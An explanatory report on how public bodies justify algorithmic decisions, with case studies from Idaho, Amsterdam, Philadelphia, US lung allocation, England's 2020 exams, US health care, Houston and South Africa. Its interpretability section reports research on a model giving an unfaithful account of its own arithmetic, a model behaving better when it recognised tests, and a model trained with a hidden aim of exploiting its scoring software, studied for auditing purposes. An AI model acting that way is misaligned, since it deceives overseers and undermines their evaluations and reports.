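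When the state cut people's budgets, it refused to disclose the formula and called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets", according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil-liberties group that represented them in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. A court order forced the state to make the formula public, and the ACLU hired experts to examine the formula and the data used to create it.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the state began with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. In another 643, the Medicaid number matched nothing in the state's systems. One of the remaining records gave a budget of $24 million, and 243 had obviously incomplete totals for the care that Medicaid had paid for. The state loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 because the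 others lacked crucial assessment data. Nobody at the department looked into why at the time. The state therefore based the formula on about a fifth of the original records.

The state argued that 733 records were still enough for statistical purposes. The judge answered that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too, and a lack of quality control. He was right to worry, because a large sample doesn't correct for errors that are all in the same direction. Suppose one record in ten showed only half of what a person's care had cost, but looked plausible enough to keep. The formula would then set budgets about 5 per cent too low, which is $1,500 for someone whose care costs $30,000. Testing it on other records from the same database wouldn't reveal this, because they would contain the same error. The state's own analyst also found that one region was substantially underrepresented,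 which he attributed to a change in how that region kept its database.

The state had evidence from outcomes that something was wrong. One official estimated that about 15 per cent of participants might need a larger budget than the tool gave them. When staff still reconsidered budgets on request, they raised 62 per cent of those they reviewed. That figure shows that many budgets were too low, but not whether the formula, the assessments or the data were to blame. The state had never checked how many people received too little, and it had not recalculated the tool each year, although it knew it needed to. It pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget. The judge replied that this could be true while hundreds of others had too little.

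He held that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily, in breach of constitutional due process. He ordered the state to improve it together with the participants' lawyers and to test it regularly. Disclosure had revealed serious defects in the data, but the two sides' experts disagreed about how to correct the tool.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried much harder than Idaho. Its Smart Check model flagged welfare applications that seemed to deserve investigation, and staff still made every decision. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable model of the same kind as Caruana's. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

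Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describe the city's test of a model meant to detect welfare fraud. The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The city ran the model on recent applications and had experts re-examine the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

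The city then gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals among past cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that hadn't. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. It had hoped for fewer investigations and a higher share that found something. Instead, the model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at picking out those that deserved it. The bias had also changed direction. This table shows which group each method wrongly flagged more often, and by how much where the sources give a figure:

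| | Caseworkers | First version of the model | Corrected model in the live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women | Men, by 14% | Women, by 22% |
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Dutch |

In November 2023 the alderman for social affairs stopped the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

Anyone could read how each of the 15 inputs affected the score, but this didn't reveal the problems, partly because the problems depended on who applied as well as on the model. More than half of the past investigations used for training had turned out to be justified, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients. Suppose a model flags 70 per cent of the applications that deserve investigation and 30 per cent of those that don't. If half of 1,000 applications deserve it, the model flags 500, 30 per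 cent of them wrongly. If only 70 of 1,000 deserve it, the same model, with every curve unchanged, flags 328, 85 per cent of them wrongly.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have dealt with the excess of wrong flags by raising the threshold, but it found no such simple explanation for the new bias. Chance may account for some of it, because 1,600 applications is not many. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be about 22 per cent higher. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise about 15 per cent of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. The project's manager wanted another year of testing, and accepted that the city couldn't say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating.

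Output tests, like Adebayo's explanations, find only the faults somebody thinks to test for. The city had not tested how the model treated parents. Lighthouse Reports did, and found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that the correction for nationality had widened this gap. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, European data-protection law prevented the city from sharing individual results, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals. Outsiders can therefore test a system for faults its owner overlooked, without seeing anyone's file.

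The results of a pilot also have to reach the public. *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, lists two advantages of the model, that it treats groups more equally than the existing process and that it judges applications better than staff do. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after it stopped the pilot. The entry now marks the model as out of use but still lists both advantages.

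### Tracing the workings of a language model

A language model that summarises asylum interviews has no list of 15 inputs to read, so researchers are trying to trace the inner workings of such models instead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They replaced parts of it with a stand-in whose components often correspond to recognisable concepts, and mapped how these components influenced one another on a single prompt. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, components for Texas contributed to the answer, Austin. Replacing these with components for California changed the answer to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the map was right about this step.

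The researchers gained satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This doesn't mean the method explains a quarter of everything the model does, because they chose the prompts, and even a successful map leaves out part of the computation. Understanding the map for a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. A ministry could investigate a few worrying summaries this way, but not thousands of interviews.

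Such methods have already found things that output tests would miss. Lindsey's group asked the model to add 36 and 59. Internally, one path estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When the group asked how it had reached 95, the model described carrying the one. The answer was correct and the description was plausible, so nobody could have seen the mismatch from the text alone.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, reports that the model often recognised when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Its ordinary test results had therefore made it look somewhat safer than it was. If a public body's model can distinguish test files from real ones, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will treat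 real claimants.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit errors in the software that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed. Four teams is a small sample, and the successful teams could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show how much studying the internals contributed. It does suggest that a public body should ask its supplier for more than permission to send test prompts.

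Google DeepMind researchers got a less encouraging result the same year when they used a sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for finding concepts inside a model, to detect harmful requests. On requests unlike the training examples, the autoencoder did worse than a simple classifier that used the model's internal activity directly. Companies have since replaced the models in these studies, and the results may not carry over to newer ones.

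### Deciding what counts as a fault

Neither tests nor tracing can settle whether a pattern is a fault. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of Smart Check:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, as a share of applicants who did not deserve investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
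| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On three of these measures, the model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants. On the last, it disadvantaged Dutch applicants, because a larger share of the flags against them were mistaken. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Until it chose, its engineers could not say that the model had a fault or that changing the weights had reduced it. Someone who cared most about the last measure would have said that the change made the model worse, because the gap between the groups on that measure grew.

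Whether the asthma pattern is a fault also depends on the model's purpose. A hospital that planned to keep sending asthmatic patients to intensive care could use their low predicted risk to forecast next year's deaths. Using the same prediction to decide who needs a bed is dangerous. Writing down this second purpose might have led somebody to ask whether deaths after treatment are a good guide to who needs treatment, but it would not have shown that the model went wrong on asthma and chest pain.

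Amsterdam had stated its purpose and chosen its measure of fairness before the pilot began, so its staff knew which numbers to watch. Those numbers were bad enough that the city stopped the pilot. To repair the model, staff would also have needed to know why it wrongly flagged more women than men, and neither the city's definition of fairness nor the 15 readable curves showed this.

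## How far value judgements can be made explicit

Amsterdam could choose a measure of fairness for Smart Check even though nobody knew why the model wrongly flagged more women than men. A public body can likewise state some other value judgements as numbers, which it can choose and publish without examining how its model works. One is the cost ratio, which determines how high a score must be before the body should act on it.

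### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, C_false the harm of investigating an honest claimant, and C_miss the harm of leaving a fraud alone. Investigating does harm only if the claimant is honest, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × C_false. Leaving the claim alone does harm only if it is fraudulent, so the expected harm is p × C_miss. Investigating is therefore better when

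(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

Adding p × C_false to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two harms gives the rule

investigate when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so nobody has to put a price on either.

| Value judgement | Calculation | Investigate above |
|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes are equally bad | 1 / (1 + 1) | 0.5 |
| A missed fraud is four times worse | 1 / (1 + 4) | 0.2 |
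| A false accusation is four times worse | 4 / (4 + 1) | 0.8 |

People who have never seen the model can have an opinion about the first column and can see when the threshold ought to change. Suppose they think a missed fraud is four times as bad as an investigation that means some paperwork for an honest claimant. If the office began to suspend payments during investigations, they might consider the two mistakes equally bad, and the threshold should then rise from 0.2 to 0.5. *How to account for automated decision systems in the public domain?* treats the choice of acceptable error rates as an important value judgement and says authorities should make their analysis of errors understandable.

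The rule leaves out the staff time that each investigation takes. If that time is counted as a harm of K, the threshold becomes (C_false + K) / (C_false + C_miss). With harms of 1 and 4 and a K of 0.5, it rises from 0.2 to 0.3. An office may also have too few staff to follow the rule. If 900 claims exceed the threshold but the office can investigate only 500, it will take the 500 with the highest scores, and whoever set the staff budget will have decided how much fraud goes uninvestigated.

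The rule also requires calibrated scores. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 20 per cent of the claims that score 0.20 turn out to be fraudulent. The benefits office's scores are not calibrated, because it investigated 500 claims that scored above 0.60 and found fraud in 200, when calibrated scores would have meant at least 300. If the threshold of 0.60 were read as a probability, it would imply that a needless investigation is one and a half times as bad as a missed fraud (0.60 / 0.40). That would be a strange view for the office to hold, since it thinks investigations cause only paperwork and worry.

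To find the ratio it applies in practice, the office should look at the claims just above the line. If 10 of the 40 claims that score between 0.60 and 0.62 are fraudulent, it is investigating people with a 25 per cent probability of fraud, and so treats a missed fraud as three times as bad as a needless investigation. The 40 per cent average for all 500 claims would be misleading because it includes the most obvious frauds.

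The office can correct the scores without inspecting the model, by replacing each one with the share of fraud it has found among claims with similar scores. To do this, it needs to check a random sample of low-scoring claims. It should also check the corrected scores separately for each district. A corrected score of 0.25 might mean a 15 per cent chance of fraud in one district and 35 per cent in another. If the office used 0.25 as the threshold for investigation in both, it would be treating a missed fraud as nearly six times as bad as a needless investigation in the first district, but less than twice as bad in the second.

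Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful, though. About 3 per cent of claims are fraudulent, so a model that gave every claim a score of 0.03 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which to investigate.

### Two measures of fairness that conflict

Suppose the office wants its flags to be equally reliable in two groups of 1,000 claimants, and wants to miss the same share of fraud in both. It achieves both aims, because in each group 60 per cent of its flags are correct and it misses 40 per cent of frauds. But 20 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second have committed fraud.

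| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 200 | 400 |
| Frauds flagged | 120 | 240 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 80 | 160 |
| All honest claimants | 800 | 600 |
| Share of honest claimants flagged | 10% | 26.7% |

An honest person in the second group is more than two and a half times as likely to face an investigation. If b is the base rate (the share of the group that committed fraud), v the share of flags that are correct, and m the share of frauds missed, then

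share of honest people flagged = b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). When v and m are the same in both groups, the share of honest people flagged can be equal only if the base rates are also equal, or if the flags catch no honest people or no frauds. The relationship doesn't depend on how the decisions are made, so interpretable models, opaque models and teams of caseworkers all have this problem.

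The office could flag only 10 per cent of honest people in the second group, but then either the share of frauds it missed or the share of its flags that were correct would have to change. If it still missed 40 per cent of frauds in that group, 80 per cent of its flags would have to be correct, so a flag would be stronger evidence against a member of the second group than of the first. This would require a model that distinguished better between honest and dishonest people in the second group. If 60 per cent of its flags were still correct, it could flag only 60 honest people and 90 frauds, and would miss more than three-quarters of the fraud in that group.

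Much of the dispute over COMPAS was about this. ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend, the questionnaire had rated about 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23 per cent of white defendants. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a higher-risk rating was correct about equally often for both groups. Both claims were roughly true, which was possible because the recorded rate of reoffending was higher among black defendants.

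A public body therefore has to choose a measure, and can say which it chose and why. Where the main harm is a needless investigation, the share of honest people flagged seems the better measure, because it shows how that harm is distributed between groups. An official deciding how far to trust a flag needs to know how often flags are correct in each group.

Even a well-explained choice depends on base rates taken from records. If 40 per cent of each group had committed fraud, but past investigators had found only half of the fraud in the first group and all of it in the second, the records would show the 20 and 40 per cent in the example.

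### Philadelphia's ratio of ten to one

Philadelphia's probation department used an opaque model with a cost ratio it had chosen itself. Richard Berk, a statistician and criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues describe the work in *Forecasting Murder within a Population of Probationers and Parolees* (2009). They used more than 60,000 past cases to forecast who would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years of starting supervision. About one person in a hundred was charged with either crime in that time.

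A model that minimised the number of mistakes, like the stadium's face recognition, would have counted a missed killer and a false alarm as equally bad, and so would have predicted that nobody would be charged. The department preferred to count a missed killer as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

Berk's group used a random forest, which consists of hundreds of decision trees that vote on each case, too many for anyone to follow. Each tree learns from its own random sample of past cases, and the researchers could change how many people who later offended went into these samples. The more they included, the more people the forest flagged. The department could ask for about ten false alarms for every missed case without understanding the trees, and the researchers adjusted the samples until the forest produced that ratio.

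On 30,000 cases held back for testing, the forest flagged 137 of the 322 people who were later charged and missed the other 185. It also flagged 1,764 people who were not charged. That is 9.5 false alarms for each miss, close to the ratio the department had asked for.

However, making ten false alarms for every miss isn't the same as treating a miss as ten times worse. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 10, the forecasts caused 1,764 + 1,850 = 3,614 units of harm. Flagging nobody would have caused only 3,220. On these figures, the forecasts were worth acting on only if a miss was at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm (1,764 / 137). The department may well have believed that, since a false alarm meant closer supervision and a miss could mean a death. But an official who read "ten to one" as a statement about harm would have misunderstood the model. A public body should therefore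 publish the numbers of false alarms and misses as well as their ratio.

It should also publish them where the people affected will see them. The department later used random forests to sort people into high, medium and low risk, and supervised those rated high risk more closely. *An Algorithm That Grants Freedom, or Takes It Away* (Metz and Satariano, 2020) reports that Darnell Gates, one of the people sorted this way, did not know an algorithm had classified him until New York Times reporters told him.

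### The weights for donated lungs

A cost ratio compares two kinds of mistake, but some decisions have to balance many more aims. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules that rank patients for organs from deceased donors. The non-profit organisation UNOS has long operated it, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). The old rules for lungs sorted patients into classes with hard boundaries, such as whether their hospital was inside a circle around the donor's. In March 2023 the network replaced them with a score out of 100:

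25 × urgency + 25 × survival after transplant + 15 × biology + 20 × child + 5 × earlier donor + 10 × closeness

Each factor is scored from 0 to 1. People get points for "biology" if their blood type, antibodies or height make a suitable lung hard to find, and for "earlier donor" if they have donated an organ.

According to UNOS, the designers wanted to distinguish clinical decisions from ethical ones. They began by estimating the weights implied by the old rules. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that distance accounted for 81 per cent of the weight and urgency for 7 per cent. The 81 per cent figure is inflated because it is based on comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, but distance still counted most at more realistic ranges.

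The network then invited people to compare the aims in pairs, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. The 196 participants included transplant professionals (44 per cent) and patients (31 per cent), and took eight minutes on average. Members of the general public gave survival after a transplant almost twice the weight of urgency, nearly the reverse of the weighting in the existing medical score. Alcorn warned the network's lung committee not to treat the exercise as an opinion survey. The committee also did the exercise, and OPTN (2021) lists the committee's final weights alongside the alternatives it sent for simulation.

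| Aim | Old rules (estimate) | Participants, 2020 | Committee | Adopted, 2023 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7 | 18 | 29 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 13 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology | 5 | 18 | 17 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Children | 4 | 22 | 31 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Earlier donors | – | 11 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Closeness | 81 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

Few people have a firm view on whether closeness deserves 6 points or 10. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that let designers specify the results they wanted and then found suitable weights. For example, a user could ask for the fewest deaths with a median transport distance of at most 200 nautical miles. In that example, simulated deaths fell from 1,077 to 932. The researchers also found that raising the weight on closeness above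 about 10 per cent shortened journeys but increased deaths considerably, while lowering it further saved few lives, so the committee chose 10 per cent. The simulation used patients from 2009 to 2011, so its figures were only a rough guide to the 2020s, but it let the designers judge weights by their effects on deaths and transport distance.

The formula also contains value judgements that aren't weights. The old score measured survival in the first year after a transplant, whereas the new one measures it over five years. This favours patients who are expected to live longer, and so tends to disadvantage older people. A member of the public could study the 25 points for survival without noticing this.

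In October 2025 HRSA linked the new system to a rise in cases where lungs went to somebody other than the next patient on the list. The network's board responded with an emergency change that raised the weight on closeness to 15 per cent and reduced the others in proportion, according to HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. Suppose two patients differ only in urgency (0.9 against 0.6) and closeness (0.2 against 0.8). Under the 2023 weights, the more urgent patient scores 7.5 points higher on urgency and 6 lower on closeness, and so ranks first. Under the new weights, the same patient scores 7.1 higher on urgency and 9 lower on closeness, and so ranks second. The board also changed the scale for distance, which this example ignores.

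OPTN's *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (2021) records that the public had two months to comment before the board approved the 2023 policy. By contrast, HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026) announced that the new weights were already in effect, while comments remained open until July. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups had asked for an explanation in February. Commenters on HRSA's proposal complained that the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change and that early modelling suggested more deaths among high-risk patients. Neeraj Sinha, a commenter from a member institution, first criticised the change and then partly accepted it. He thought it might discourage hospitals from keeping patients on the list until they were desperately ill, which could save more years of life in the long run even if more people died waiting at first.

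Because the weights are public, critics can say exactly what they object to and supporters can answer them. But publishing the weights didn't guarantee that anyone had consulted the critics first. The published weights also don't fully describe who gets a lung if hospitals and organ agencies often depart from the list.

The same reform has stalled for kidneys. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) reports that the kidney committee had got as far as listing its goals and a set of optimised weights. In July 2025, HRSA (2025) raised concerns about a related plan to speed up the placement of kidneys that might otherwise go unused. It then told the network to pause related work on the new scoring systems until it had dealt with organs being allocated out of sequence. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that a draft procedure for hard-to-place kidneys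 was under review as of January 2026. At that point, kidneys still had no published score of this kind in force.

Babic and colleagues base one of their examples loosely on this reform, but they imagine a black box, whereas the lung score is a sum that patients can check. The lung score is good evidence that a public body can state its values as numbers, but it offers little evidence that people would accept those numbers from a system they couldn't follow.

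### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the British government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. The education secretary told the exams regulator, Ofqual, to keep grades broadly in line with earlier years. Ofqual consulted on this aim in the spring and published a detailed account of its method on 13 August, the day students got their results. Four days later, the government withdrew the calculated grades and let students have the grade their teachers had predicted if it was higher.

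The method was not machine learning, and its central formula was short. For each grade in each subject, the share of a school's students who would receive it was

P = (1 − r) × C + r × (C + q − p)

C is the share of students who got that grade at the school in recent years, q is the share expected this year from the students' earlier exam results, p is the share that earlier results would have predicted for those recent years, and r is the proportion of students whose earlier results were available. Suppose that 10 per cent of a school's physics students usually got an A, that their earlier results would have predicted 14 per cent, and that the earlier results of this year's students predict 20 per cent. If r is 1, the school's share of As is 10 + 20 − 14 = 16 per cent, or four in a class of 25. Those As went to the four students whom their teachers had ranked highest, and the fifth could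 not get one however good her work was.

The formula and its goal are therefore both easy to explain. Teachers' generous predictions would have raised the proportion of A and A* grades from about 25 per cent in 2019 to nearly 38 per cent. Ofqual put consistency with earlier years ahead of protecting strong students at weak schools from the risk of too low a grade. Almost 40 per cent of the calculated grades were below the teachers' predictions.

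Another choice, which looked purely technical, favoured private schools. Because statistics are unreliable for very small classes, Ofqual used teachers' predictions for groups of five or fewer and gave them some weight in groups of up to about 15. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points over the previous year, compared with about 2 points at state comprehensives. This advantage came from applying a reasonable statistical precaution to an unequal school system, not from any stated aim.

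Pamuk considers the case a success for system-level justification. The government explained its aims and which schools lost and why, so the public could trace unfair results to particular choices and identify who was responsible. The head of Ofqual and the most senior civil servant at the education department lost their posts. With a counterfactual explanation, good students at state schools would have been told to work harder, and a list of variables would have left people unsure whether the results reflected a real pattern or a flaw. She adds that the algorithm broke no law, and that people judged it by a political standard and were angry at a system that yet again favoured private schools.

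She is right that the public could reject the aim because it knew what the aim was. But the aim had been public for months without causing much protest. Most of the protest came when students could compare their grades with their teachers' predictions, so the individual results seem to have mattered at least as much as the explanation. Her claim about the law is also untested, because the government gave way before a court had ruled on the challenges campaigners were preparing.

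The withdrawal didn't remove the trade-off. It helped students who had been marked down unfairly, but it also allowed the grade inflation that Ofqual had tried to prevent, and universities had to find places for many more students who now met their offers.

### Health spending in place of health need

Ofqual at least designed its system to pursue the goal it had announced. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a system for which this was not true. American hospitals and insurers used a commercial model to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. The stated aim was to help those who needed it most, but the model predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost looks like a reasonable measure of need, because sick people's care generally costs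 more.

The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital with their medical records. The model did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The model therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the score that automatically qualified patients for consideration, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. If the hospital had chosen equally sick people regardless of race, the share of qualifying patients who were black would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

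A calibration check on predicted costs would have found little wrong. Setting the threshold after careful debate about how to weigh false positives against false negatives would not have helped either, because the threshold would have applied to the chance of having high costs instead of the chance of being ill.

The researchers also trained three models of their own on the same records. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs such as those of emergency visits, and the third the number of active chronic illnesses. Black patients made up about 14 per cent of the highest-scoring group with the first model and almost 27 per cent with the third. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent. The choice of what to predict therefore had a large effect on who got help, though engineers may regard it as a detail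 of the data.

It was also a choice that anyone could have written down. Under design publicity, the hospital would have had to publish "greatest health need" and "predicted spending" next to each other, and a doctor or patient might have asked whether they were the same thing. Finding out how much they differed, though, required independent measures of health, such as blood pressure and blood tests. The researchers had these and didn't need to inspect the model's inner workings, but a benefits office often has no comparable data.

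### What stays buried in the records

A public body can state a value judgement if somebody there has to make a choice and knows it. Such choices include cost ratios, measures of fairness, weights, the quantity a model predicts and exemptions for small classes. The consequences of a choice are harder to foresee, but the body can often find them by testing the system on an earlier year's cases and comparing its effects on different groups. Such a test could have shown how much the exemption for small classes benefited private schools.

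Judgements that earlier officials made case by case are much harder to state. Caseworkers' decisions about whom to visit, what to count as fraud and when to give somebody the benefit of the doubt affected the records from which a model learns. Nobody chose the overall pattern, and the people who made the decisions may have left. Spending on health care likewise reflects many decisions about whom to treat, most of them made by people who did not know that a model would later learn from the bills.

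These buried judgements can change the meaning of a public body's written ones. Suppose the benefits office announces that a missed fraud is four times as bad as a needless investigation, and sets its threshold for investigation at 0.2. It has calibrated its scores against confirmed fraud. In one district, past investigators found nearly all the fraud, so a claim that scores 0.2 has about a 20 per cent chance of being fraudulent. In another, they found only half, so the same score means a chance of about 40 per cent. There the office is acting as though a missed fraud were only one and a half times as bad as a needless investigation (0.6 / 0.4). The office therefore investigates claimants in the first district on weaker grounds, although the published ratio is the same for everyone.

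Random checks would reveal part of the difference if the investigators in both districts were equally thorough. They would still miss fraud that investigators don't recognise and include cases that investigators wrongly treat as fraud. The office can publish its definition of fraud and an estimate of how much it misses, but it can't know exactly how many mistakes remain undetected.

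## What people, courts and the public have needed to challenge decisions

A complaint from somebody affected by a decision may reveal mistakes that a public body's own checks miss. That person may believe the body got their case wrong, or that the rule it applied is unfair or unlawful. Teachers in Houston suspected errors in their own scores, while campaigners in South Africa objected to the published rules of a poverty grant. Their lawsuits depended on very different evidence.

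### Houston's secret formula

Between 2011 and 2016 the school district of Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly by value-added scores, which compare the progress of a teacher's pupils in tests with the progress a statistical model predicts. The software company SAS Institute calculated the scores with a system called EVAAS and treated its method as a trade secret. Education Week (2017) reports that even the district couldn't see how the company calculated them. The scores were a significant part of the evaluations that the district could use to dismiss teachers. According to Courthouse News, the district announced a goal of dismissing 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

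The Houston Federation of Teachers sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars a state from taking someone's property without due process of law, and a secure job can count as property. The union argued that a teacher facing dismissal had a right to hear the evidence in enough detail to show that the decision was a mistake.

Judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss this claim in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (4 May 2017). He found that teachers had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correct, though the scores could be wrong because of mistakes in the data entry or the code. The school district conceded that teachers couldn't recalculate their own scores. The teachers' expert had also tried and failed, despite seeing far more of the code than any teacher could.

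The scores also depended on one another. In a much simplified example, a district has four teachers, and each teacher's score is her pupils' average gain minus the average gain for all four. A clerk has recorded teacher D's gain as 16 instead of 8.

| Teacher | Recorded gain | Score | Correct gain | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −3 | 10 | −1 |
| B | 12 | −1 | 12 | +1 |
| C | 14 | +1 | 14 | +3 |
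| D | 16 | +3 | 8 | −3 |

B's own file is correct, but the mistake about D moves B from above average to below. She couldn't discover this from the formula and her own data without also seeing D's. The Houston district had warned teachers that correcting one person's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everybody else's score.

The teachers lost their other arguments. They had claimed the scores were too unreliable to judge anyone by, but the judge held that the Constitution required only a rational connection between the scores and a legitimate aim, such as better teaching. Even an imprecise measure can pass that test. He therefore didn't decide whether value-added scores identify good teachers.

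His ruling allowed the due-process claim to go to trial, but the two sides settled in October 2017 without anyone establishing whether the teachers' scores had been right. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they couldn't verify. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said this ended the practice in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards. SAS kept its algorithm secret, as the judge had thought it could. In his view, the proper remedy when a secret algorithm denies people due process is to stop using it for such decisions, not to force the company to publish it.

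### South Africa's relief grant

Anyone could read the rules of South Africa's Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant. The grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to working-age adults who have almost no money, and about eight million people receive it. Since April 2022 people have had to apply online. The social security agency, SASSA, looks for applicants' names in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also runs an automated check with their banks and refuses the grant if deposits in the month exceed a limit, now R624.

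An applicant could understand every step of such a refusal and still be right to object to it. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that a deposit may be a loan or money received on someone else's behalf. If a woman with no earnings borrows R650 for a funeral, the check counts the loan as income. It can also count money twice when it moves within a family. If a man earns R400 from odd jobs, lends it to his sister and gets it back in the same month, his account will show deposits of R800.

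The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in the High Court in Pretoria. Judge Twala (2025) ruled largely in their favour on 23 January in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*.

| Rule | Problem for eligible people | Court's order |
|---|---|---|
| Applications only online | Many have no smartphone, internet connection or computer skills | SASSA's offices must accept applications too |
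| Any deposit can count as income | Loans and other people's money disqualify them | Income means regular money from work, business or investments |
| Checks against government databases | Out-of-date entries disqualify them | Rule invalid |
| Automated bank checks | The check ignores what a deposit was for | Rule invalid |
| No new evidence on appeal | They can't explain a deposit or correct an old entry | Applicants may submit new evidence |
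| Payments stop when the year's budget runs out | SASSA could approve them and not pay | Rule invalid |
| R370 a month and a limit of R624 | Both amounts have lost value, and the food poverty line was R760 in 2023 | Government must plan to raise both |

The judge accepted that a programme of this size needs safeguards against fraud. He upheld a question on the form about all the money an applicant had received in the past month, including gifts, as long as SASSA didn't treat all of it as income.

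His main objection was that the government was using the checks to save money by keeping out people the grant was meant to help. The South African Constitution gives people who can't support themselves a right to social assistance, and the state must take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to provide it. Officials estimated that 18.3 million people were eligible but budgeted for 10.5 million. When the stricter rules took effect in April 2022, applications fell from over 15.8 million to about 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The government also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 then, so the figures don't show how many people the online form and the bank checks excluded. But SASSA itself had called the bank check "a blunt instrument" in its reports, which made it harder for the government to present the check as reliable.

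The judge also applied the duty to explain policies that the Constitutional Court had set out in *Mazibuko*, a case about free water in Johannesburg. This duty is a legal demand for system-level justification: when people challenge a policy on social rights, the government must disclose its research, the alternatives it considered and the reasons for its choice. The government had not explained to the judge's satisfaction why SRD applicants couldn't apply at an office, as applicants for other grants could. It complained that the campaigners' choice of court procedure gave it no opportunity to produce its record and reasons. The judge answered that it could have given its reasons in the several affidavits it had filed.

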